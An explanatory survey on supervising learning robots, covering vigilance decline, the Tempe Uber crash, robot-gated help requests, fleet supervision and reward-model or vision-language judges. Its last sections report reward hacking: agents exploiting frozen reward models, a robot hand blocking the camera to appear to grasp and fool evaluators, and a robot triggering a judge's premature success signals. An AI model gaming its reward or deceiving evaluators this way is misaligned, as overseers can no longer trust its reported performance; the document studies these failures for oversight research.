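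Later experiments found the same decline in many other tasks. A 1974 review cited by the National Academies reported that the decline was complete within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. These figures are group averages, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) warns that individuals rarely decline so smoothly.

People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer, and they do worse when the harmless events they have to check come faster. An agent is therefore harder to supervise well if it makes fewer mistakes or acts more often.

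### Failing to see a problem, or hesitating to report it

A supervisor who catches fewer failures may have become worse at telling failures from normal behaviour, or may simply want more evidence before acting. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of real signals that a person reports and F the share of harmless events that they wrongly report. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

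criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher c means that the person is more reluctant to report anything. Here are some made-up results for a robot's supervisor:

| | Failures caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Later, if only more reluctant | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
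| Later, if only less sensitive | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

The reluctant supervisor misses half of the failures, although they can recognise them as well as before. Their reluctance might be a reasonable adjustment. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes evidence from 30 studies that people at first expect too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether the change in sensitivity or the change in criterion matters more. In the 1970s most thought it was the criterion. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell too. On average, the drop between the first and last periods was about 0.7 times the random variation in the scores (an effect size of 0.71).

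Thomson and colleagues later objected that many of these tasks produce almost no false alarms. If F is close to zero, it can't fall much further, so a person who merely becomes more reluctant to report a target will appear to have lost sensitivity. They had people watch for the names of four-legged animals and added decoys, such as animals without four legs, to produce more false alarms. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the decoys, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured loss of sensitivity is an artefact, but not that all of it is. They also point to a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. This may be the most dangerous of the three for a robot's supervisor, who would miss even obvious failures while not looking.

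### Exhausted, bored or better occupied

Researchers disagree about why people get worse at watching a pointer over time. Grier et al. (2003) argue that the task is hard work, even though it seems easy, and that prolonged effort drains a limited capacity for attention. A rival theory is that people get bored, so they do the task mindlessly or think about something else. A third is that attention doesn't run out, but people gradually decide, often without noticing, that it would be better spent elsewhere.

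*Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (2023) supports the first theory over boredom. Participants had to hold back a response to occasional targets. Their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks of trials when the task was demanding, but stayed at about 65% when it was easy.

The best evidence against depletion is *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026). In the study, 595 students watched for zeros among similar-looking letters for nine minutes, with a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks. During the pauses, about half of the students saw how accurate they had been in that block. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without this feedback and by only 0.03 with it (effect sizes of −1.43 and −0.19). Both groups had the same rest, so if attention had simply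 run out, their performance should have declined at a similar rate.

Money can also help. In an experiment in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016), people began with $18 to lose, and their vigilance declined less when they expected a possible large loss than when each mistake cost 25 cents. It seems most likely that effort, boredom and motivation all contribute to the decline, to different degrees in different jobs. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still call the cause a central open question.

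Some researchers doubt that the decrement matters much outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that it arises because experimenters force people to keep watch over something they don't care about. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which people reading mammograms showed no decline in sensitivity. But they also cite declines during surveillance, military monitoring and automated driving, so high stakes alone don't seem to prevent the decrement.

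### The ironies of automation

Mackworth's observers only had to report a signal, but the supervisor of a machine may also have to take over. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people worse at taking over. The paper is mainly about factories and power plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and deal with anything it couldn't handle.

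People lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner, and a takeover usually comes when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. The operator also lacks context. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone taking over in an emergency has no time to do.

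Mackworth's observers still detected most of the signals after half an hour, so Bainbridge goes too far in citing Mackworth as showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. But even a modest rise in missed signals may be unacceptable when a machine's rare failures can kill someone.

If an alarm does the watching instead, someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A person also can't check in real time whether a faster computer is following its rules. At best, they can judge whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the computer may have been installed because human judgement wasn't good enough.

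Reliability makes all of this worse. An operator whose machine often needs help gets regular practice and has a reason to keep watching, so a machine that rarely needs help may require the most investment in training. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Deliberately making the computer fail more often would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Reliability also limits how much the students' accuracy scores could help a robot's supervisor, because the scores required a steady supply of targets with known answers, which a reliable robot doesn't provide.

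For a learning agent, the loss of skill has a further cost, because the agent may copy a clumsy rescue.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a detailed timeline.

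Uber required its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. After 19 minutes of automated driving, this operator was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

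An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, so it was roughly 110 metres away when it detected the pedestrian. Police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so it needed about 22 metres to stop. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled another 30 metres before braking. One second before impact, the car had 20 metres or less left, which was too short a distance to stop in. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that in a police re-enactment the driver could see an officer standing at the spot from at least 194 metres away.

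The car's design made the operator's job harder. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, but the car did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but the operator had to discover this failure by looking at the road.

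The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It ruled out fatigue and described the long distraction as typical of "automation complacency". Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB blamed the operator for a loss of vigilance that was inevitable after the car had completed the route 72 times without incident.

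The operator was looking at a phone, so the crash is poor evidence for the decline that Mackworth measured in how well people spot signals while trying to watch. It fits Bainbridge's argument better, because Uber relied on the operator's constant attention as its main protection against a collision, but the routine drives gave her little reason to think that her attention mattered.

### Drivers who stayed attentive

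In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019) recorded Tesla owners in everyday driving, including more than 100,000 miles with Autopilot on, and examined what the drivers were doing when they took back control. More encouragingly, the drivers generally remained attentive enough to deal with difficult situations, even though they used Autopilot for about a third of their miles.

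This doesn't contradict Bainbridge. Drivers had to step in for Autopilot about once every nine miles, which gave them frequent practice and reminders of its limits. They were also driving their own cars and chose when to use the system, whereas Uber's operators were paid to repeat fixed routes. The results show that people can supervise an imperfect machine well, but not what the same drivers would do if they had to step in only once every 10,000 miles.

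### Why teachers give less feedback over time

Teachers of learning agents often give less feedback as a session goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this could be due to fatigue, but also to the agent's progress. A teacher might see nothing left to correct, or might have raised their standards and stopped praising behaviour that has become normal.

The agent should respond differently depending on why the teacher is giving less feedback. A satisfied teacher will speak up again if the agent gets worse, so the agent can safely carry on. A tired or distracted teacher may not notice the decline. If the teacher's standards have changed, the agent shouldn't read the missing praise as disapproval.

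Counting button presses doesn't show why feedback declines. MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment shows that teachers' standards can change, but it didn't measure how often people gave feedback, so it can't show how much of the usual decline comes from changing standards. A more direct test is to make the agent behave worse once feedback drops off. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) did this in *How Humans Teach Agents*, and teachers responded with more feedback. So at least some of them had still been watching, and had been quiet because the agent was doing well. Outside a game, though, it is risky to make an agent behave worse to check whether its supervisor is watching.

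Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tried a safer approach in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. In a study with 51 people, they added a display of either the agent's past performance or its uncertainty about what the teacher wanted. Both displays led people to train for longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display produced better agents. Li and colleagues suggest that people work to improve whichever measure they are shown.

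More recent studies have not settled how much fatigue contributes. The inconsistent scores that Ji and Chen found could come from lapses of attention or changing standards. Workload questionnaires usually collect one rating after the session, so they can't show when people began to tire. Many teaching experiments last only 10 to 15 minutes, while performance in a typical vigilance task declines over 20 to 35 minutes. The results of these experiments may overstate how good the feedback would be in the second hour.

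### Agents that are too fast or run too long

Even an alert teacher needs time to react. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and its feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their TurtleBot acted every 33 milliseconds, so it took 6 to 24 more actions before the feedback arrived. Credit assignment like TAMER's can allow for the delay, but the feedback still comes too late to prevent the action.

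A teacher can prevent harm only if the danger is visible for longer than it takes to notice it, decide and act. Suppose the corridor robot moves towards the stairs at one metre per second and its teacher takes 0.8 seconds to press the stop button. The teacher has to recognise the danger while the robot's distance from the edge is at least 80 centimetres plus its braking distance. Slowing the robot gives the teacher more time, as slowing the Atari games did for Saunders and colleagues, but it makes the robot less useful. Bainbridge concludes that the response to failures that unfold within a few seconds must be automatic. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the system should not be built.

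A person may also be too slow to check every action. If each observation takes 0.1 seconds, the minimum Saunders and colleagues give, judging every action of a robot that acts 30 times a second would take three hours for each hour of operation. The teacher can judge longer stretches of behaviour instead, but may then miss a brief mistake.

If the agent runs overnight, the person watching it also needs sleep. Hemmerich and colleagues report that lack of sleep makes the vigilance decrement worse, especially in demanding tasks, and that alertness also varies with the time of day. Even if several people worked short shifts, each would spend most of the time watching a competent agent do nothing wrong, and would need time to catch up before taking over. Corrections made to a recording in the morning would come too late to prevent an accident during the night.

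Some robots are slow and safe enough for a teacher to do something else between judgments. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that tries unfamiliar actions only when a person is watching and otherwise prefers actions the person has already approved. Twelve people taught it to sort cups while copying out a list of words by hand. They copied 77.5% more words when the robot asked for attention when it was uncertain than when they decided for themselves when to look. The robot received 48.5% less feedback and performed no worse. Each test lasted only twelve actions, though, and most actions took about a minute, so people had plenty of time to look up.

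## Can the agent ask for help only when it needs it?

Kessler Faulkner's cup-sorting robot called its teachers when it was uncertain, so they could do other work in the meantime. If robots could do this reliably, nobody would have to watch them for hours, and the decline in attention during a long watch would matter much less. Researchers call such methods *robot-gated* because the robot decides when a person takes control, whereas in *human-gated* methods such as HG-DAgger the person decides.

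Robot-gated methods depend on the rule for when the robot asks for help. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues count praise minus blame for each action in each state, as Advise does. The robot asks for attention if no action in its current state has received more praise than blame and enough actions have passed since its last request. In simulation, it asked for attention on an average of 18.7 actions over 100 episodes, compared with 184.7 for a robot that asked at regular intervals, and it learned faster. But the rule relies on states recurring. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it needs a way to judge states it has never been in.

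### Unfamiliar states and risky ones

An agent can ask for help when it predicts that the teacher would act differently. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that do this. SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ from the teacher's by more than a set threshold. If so, the teacher takes over until the classifier predicts agreement again. Control can pass back and forth many times when the difference is close to the threshold. LazyDAgger sets a stricter condition for returning control to the robot. While the teacher is in control, it compares the robot's proposed action with the teacher's actual action. In Hoque and colleagues' tests, the difference had to fall to a quarter of the original threshold before the robot could continue.

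However, it doesn't always matter if the agent acts differently from the teacher. A gripper can take many paths through empty space, but a small error matters when it is about to grasp something. ThriftyDAgger therefore bases requests for help on the novelty of the state and the risk of failure instead.

It trains five copies of the policy on different random samples of the teacher's data and measures novelty as the variance of the actions they propose. The copies tend to agree in familiar states and disagree in unfamiliar ones. If they propose steering angles of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they propose −20, 0, 5, 10 and 30 degrees, it is 260.

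A state can also be familiar but difficult, such as the moment when a robot has to thread a ring over a peg. Another network therefore estimates Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task after taking action a in state s. The risk is 1 − Q(s, a), and the robot calls the teacher if

novelty > δ or risk > β.

The teacher keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the teacher's and the risk is below the median for the states the robot has visited.

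The software sets the thresholds δ and β according to how often the teacher is willing to be called. If the teacher accepts calls on 1% of steps, it sets each threshold so that 1% of the robot's earlier states exceed it. In one test, novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the intended 1%.

A budget controls how often the robot calls for help, but not how much danger it is in when it doesn't call. With a budget of 1%, a robot that acts once per second would call roughly 864 times a day, whether it was a beginner or nearly perfect. Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget at night, when fewer people are available. That would reduce calls, but the robot would need help just as often.

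A simulated robot arm trained on the ring task for 10,000 steps while a person corrected it. Working alone afterwards, the arm succeeded in 73 of 100 runs with ThriftyDAgger, 57 with HG-DAgger, 48 with LazyDAgger and 24 with SafeDAgger. Removing either the novelty rule or the risk rule lowered ThriftyDAgger's result to 49. But the person controlled the arm for 4,153 steps with ThriftyDAgger and only 1,705 with HG-DAgger, so some of the advantage may come from more human data. In a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger did slightly worse than HG-DAgger (52 against 56).

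### Ten people with three robots each

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to look after three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime told them that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had no time for the game. These are the averages per session:

| Method | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Card pairs found |
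|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. Participants reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it hard to keep track of three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and found that SafeDAgger interrupted them too often.

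This is good evidence that the choice of trigger matters to real people. But even with ThriftyDAgger, the three robots needed help so often that people spent 365 of the session's 626 seconds, more than half, controlling one of them.

### Stalled progress

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) present SPARQ, a method in which the robot asks for help when it isn't making progress. It asks for the right action if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only if it has some of its query budget left and has waited long enough since its last question.

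They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, and describe no human participants:

| When the robot asks | Final success rate | Share of query budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions compared with always asking, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika think the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time. They report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, but they leave testing this with several random seeds to future work. The experiment shows that the robot could manage with fewer questions, but gives little reason to think that stalled progress is a good signal for when to ask.

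The word-copying study by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues supports the same conclusion. People copied an average of 77 words when they chose for themselves when to look, 120 when the robot called them at regular intervals, and 136 when it called only if uncertain. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from having the robot do the scheduling. The uncertainty rule added the rest and reduced the amount of feedback by a quarter compared with regular calls.

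### States with no way back

A robot that pushes its only object off the table can't practise until someone puts it back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to recognise such irreversible states. The robot calls for help when its estimated probability of recovering falls below 0.5. During training, it also gets a penalty for entering states it can't leave.

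The classifier needs labelled examples, but a person doesn't have to label every state. Once a robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so the person only needs to find when it got stuck. In a recording of 1,000 steps, they can check step 500 first. If the robot could still recover at that point, they check step 750 next. If it couldn't, they check step 250. About ten checks are enough to label the whole recording. In a simulated maze, this method took 3,260 labels for 200,000 states.

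In two simulated object-handling tasks, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps. At one step per second, that would be one call every seven hours. Each call also required 13 to 17 labels on average. Xie and colleagues describe no human participants and leave tests on real robots to future work. The method suits accidents that are easy to undo, because the robot asks for help after getting stuck. For accidents such as falling down stairs, the robot has to ask beforehand.

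### When the robot doesn't notice that it is failing

The main weakness of all these rules is that the robot calls for help only if its own estimates show that something is wrong, and those estimates can fail along with the policy. Suppose the corridor robot has only seen a glass door open. When the door is closed, the image looks almost the same, so all five copies of the policy may give the same command to drive forward. The risk network learned from the same experience, so it may also predict success.

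In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, the robots missed many failures. With a person ready to help, the trained LazyDAgger robot still failed in 9 of 20 test runs. A version of ThriftyDAgger that used only the risk rule failed in 8 of 20, and it called for help only about once every three successful runs. The full version succeeded in all 20, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence). During training, the full version failed in 10 of 86 runs even though help was available, compared with none of 83 when a person watched and decided when to step in.

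In Xie and colleagues' method, a missed failure can waste a lot of time. If the classifier doesn't detect that the robot has dropped its peg, the robot may keep practising without it until the next scheduled reset, which in their experiment could be up to 100,000 steps away.

A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more needless calls. The numbers below are invented. They describe 1,000 two-minute docking runs, 20 of which would fail without help:

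| Call if predicted risk is above | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless calls | Share of calls that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 50 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 1 | 300 | 6% |

The best threshold depends on how bad a failure is. Suppose each call takes two minutes of a person's time. If a missed failure takes 100 minutes to repair, the threshold of 0.5 uses the least time, at 532 minutes in total. If it takes 1,000 minutes, the threshold of 0.1 uses the least. But if a failure means falling down the stairs onto someone, none of these thresholds is acceptable, because even the most cautious one misses a failure about every 33 hours.

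Needless calls can also distract people from the ones that matter. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement. In a windstorm, it would keep showing trees in the car park. Similarly, a system that directs people to the robot making the least progress may keep sending them to one that has a broken wheel and would be better abandoned. Olsen and Goodrich also found that people often notice a problem before the robot does. A robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end, so its measure of progress looks good, and only someone watching can see that it will have to turn back.

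### The cost of an interruption

Even a necessary call for help takes more time than the correction itself, because the person has to stop what they are doing, work out what has happened to the robot, and later return to their own task. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which frequent interruptions made people worse at complex tasks, and interruptions harmed performance more on complex tasks than on simple ones.

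Hoque and colleagues include the cost of switching in their definition of the burden on the supervisor:

burden = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the average length of a takeover. In the ring task, the burden over 10,000 steps of training was 334L + 1,540 for SafeDAgger and 84L + 4,153 for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger is therefore easier on the person only if each switch costs more than about ten steps. At the pace of the user study, that would be around 20 seconds. This seems plausible for someone doing demanding work, but a person sitting at the controls with nothing else to do might switch faster.

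Olsen and Goodrich divide the work of helping a robot into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They think understanding the situation is probably what most limits how many robots one person can manage. A person who looks through a robot's front camera can't see what is beside or behind it, so they have to remember what is there or look around again. If software chooses the robot, the person may need longer to understand the situation because they don't know why the software chose it. A display that shows the robot's surroundings and the reason for the call should help.

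### How many robots can one person look after?

If robots call only occasionally, one person can look after several of them. The number that a person can manage effectively is the *fan-out*. In Olsen and Goodrich's formula, a robot works unattended for N minutes before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and then needs I minutes of a person's time:

fan-out = (N + I) / I = N/I + 1.

With N = 9 and I = 1, each robot needs one minute in every ten, so one person can look after ten robots.

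The time I includes thinking as well as operating the controls. If the person also needs a minute to understand each robot's situation, I is 2 and the fan-out falls to 5.5. Thinking time is hard to observe directly, so in *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how long robots stay active and how many a person can run, then calculate the interaction effort from the formula. If a person can manage only 5.5 robots that each run for nine minutes, helping one must take two minutes, even if the person uses the controls for only one of them.

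A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. If the robots drive at half speed, they may run twice as long before they need help, but each one gets less done. N also depends on trust. According to *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can manage, because they don't separate how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. If someone checks a robot every four minutes when it can work alone for nine, their fan-out is 5 instead of 10.

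### When several robots call at once

The formula also assumes that robots take turns. In practice, two may call in the same minute while nobody needs help in the next. A standard queueing model shows the effect. Suppose N averages nine minutes and I averages one, but both vary randomly, and one person answers calls in order:

| Robots | Robots working, on average | Average wait for help | Time the person is busy |
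|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.5 minutes | 48% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 2.0 minutes | 83% |
| 15 | 8.8 | 5.3 minutes | 98% |

With ten robots, the formula predicts that nine will be working at any time, but the model gives 7.5. Adding five more robots gets only 1.3 more working and leaves the person almost no time to rest. Having two people look after 20 robots together helps a little, cutting the average wait from 2.0 to 1.4 minutes.

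The model is based on the assumption that each robot's problems are independent of the others'. A power cut or a faulty software update could make most of a fleet call for help at the same time, and the last robot in the queue might wait a very long time. Robots that share supervisors therefore need a safe way to wait, which is easy for an arm holding a ring but much harder for a car in a traffic lane.

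*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to allocate supervisors while the robots are still learning. All the robots share one policy, so a correction to any of them can improve the whole fleet. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching.

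Their preferred rule sends human help to stuck robots first, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, though, it sends no help to stuck robots, because people can improve the policy more by demonstrating the task than by rescuing robots that will soon get stuck again.

To compare rules, Hoque and colleagues define the *return on human effort*:

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + human time),

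where M is the number of people and N is now the number of robots. In their tests, the reward was one point per completed task, and they counted human time in hundreds of steps. Suppose 10 people help 100 robots for a total of 40,000 steps, and the robots complete 5,000 tasks. The return is 0.1 × 5,000/401, or about 1.25. If the robots did as well with half the help, it would be about 2.5.

Like the intervention fraction, this measure leaves out the time people spend waiting for something to go wrong.

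In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the preferred rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other rules. The supervisors were programs that could switch between robots instantly and always understood the situation, so the tests left out the difficulties that Olsen and Goodrich consider most important.

Hoque and colleagues also ran a test with two people and four physical robot arms that pushed a cube to a target. Their rule still did best, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The policy trained on their choices is then uncertain which push to make, so the robot asks for help even though either would work.

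### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already have small teams who help large fleets on public roads. These helpers have different amounts of control over the car. A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, has to watch it continuously and depends on a fast connection. An adviser might tell a stopped car which way to go around an obstacle, but the car still does the driving. One adviser can therefore serve many cars, provided that each car can wait safely for an answer.

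Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the US, uses remote advisers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half of the agents work in the US and half in the Philippines. Some of the US staff belong to an emergency team that responds to collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing.

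Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports a partial exception to the advice-only rule. Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo told Congress that its staff had never done this outside training.

The ratio of 43 cars per person doesn't show how often the cars need help. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and every agent were always busy, each car would get help 2.3% of the time. But some cars are parked, and the agents need spare time to keep waits short. The ratio also doesn't apply to companies that still have a safety driver in the car. The Office of Senator Markey (2026), which questioned seven companies about their remote staff, argues that fully driverless cars need much stricter standards for remote assistance than cars with a human backup.

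Even with one human agent on duty for every 43 cars, supervision around the clock takes about one full-time employee for every ten cars. Keeping 70 agents on duty at all times requires at least 294 people who each work 40 hours a week.

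## Can a learned model or another AI replace the teacher?

Even when many robots share a few supervisors, some people must always be on duty. An agent that needs thousands of hours of practice can improve without human supervision only if something else judges or corrects it. One option is a *reward model*, a neural network that learns to predict people's judgments and then scores the agent in their place. Researchers have also tried vision-language models, which take in images and text, and programs that decide when a robot needs help.

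### Comparing pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made reward models practical for agents that need far more experience than a person could watch. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it on the reward model's scores.
2. A computer selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
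3. The reward model trains on the person's answers.

The model gives every step a reward. It predicts the person's choice with the same formula as Pref-GUIDE, but uses the total reward of each clip, R_A or R_B:

P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Suppose the model gives the corridor robot a reward of 1 for each step towards the dock and −1 for each step away. Clip A shows three steps towards the dock, worth 3, and clip B shows two steps towards it and one away, worth 1. The formula predicts that the person will prefer A 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 84%. If the person prefers B, training raises the rewards for the steps in B and lowers those for the steps in A.

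### A backflip and seven Atari games

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. In less than an hour, the researchers answered 900 questions about clips of its movement, while the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The clips add up to about 45 minutes, so people saw roughly 1% of its practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

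For each Atari game, contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips, which showed about 0.55% of the agent's 50 million steps. The comparisons took about five hours, whereas watching every step at normal speed would take more than 900.

The agents learned to play most of the seven games, though often not as well as agents trained on the real score. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each game had only one run with human feedback, so luck may explain some of these differences.

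Christiano and colleagues estimate that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Human time was no longer the main obstacle, at least for games.

### Why the questions have to continue

The reward model must also score the 99% of behaviour that nobody has judged. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips of its clumsy behaviour didn't cover. If the model scores one of these too highly, training steers the agent towards it.

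Christiano and colleagues tested asking all the questions at the start of training. A program answered them using the true score, which ruled out human error, but the agents still did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore asked questions throughout training, but less and less often. In Atari, the rate fell to about half after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million.

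A reward model that has trained one good agent can still fail with the next. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. The researchers found lasting exploitation of this kind only when the feedback had stopped. If people keep giving feedback, they can mark a trick as bad once the agent starts using it often.

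GUIDE's simulated teacher and Saunders and colleagues' Blocker carry the same risk once people stop updating them.

More feedback doesn't help if the feedback is wrong. Ibarz and colleagues found that people tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated something useless, much like the positive circuits that Knox and Stone describe. OpenAI reports that a robot learned to put its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. This fooled the evaluators, so more such feedback would have reinforced the trick. The researchers had to add lines to the image to make depth easier to judge.

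### Vision-language models as judges

Christiano and colleagues trained a new reward model for every task. A vision-language model might instead judge many tasks from a video and a written instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one to rate a robot's attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction.

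They then used different judges to train a real robot arm on two tasks, and tested each resulting policy 20 times:

| Judge during training | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few tests, the gap between RoboReward and the person could be chance, but Gemini's result on the first task is too far below the person's to be explained that way. Google built that Gemini model specifically for reasoning about robots, so general skill with images and robots doesn't guarantee useful rewards. The person gave one verdict per attempt, and 6,000 training steps amount to about 86 attempts if each runs to its 70-step limit, so the person had little to do. An automatic judge would save much more human effort in longer training.

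*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did, but a program generates the answers. For example, a successful attempt ranks above a failed one, and a video played forwards ranks above one that rewinds partway through. This made it possible to learn from failed attempts that nobody had scored, in a collection of more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Across several uses, including reinforcement learning without a human judge, policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

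A vision-language model with no such training can be useless as a judge. In one example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learning to assemble a nut earned increasing predicted reward but never completed the task. The model often signaled success too early, and the robot learned to do whatever triggered those signals.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Developers can try to catch a bad judge before they use it by testing it on recorded attempts. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies (a correlation of 0.83), but a model that is accurate on average can still make a serious error.

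Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the HIL-SERL researchers) trained a simulated robot in *CriticHack* to open the middle one of several drawers, and used Robometer to judge its attempts. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

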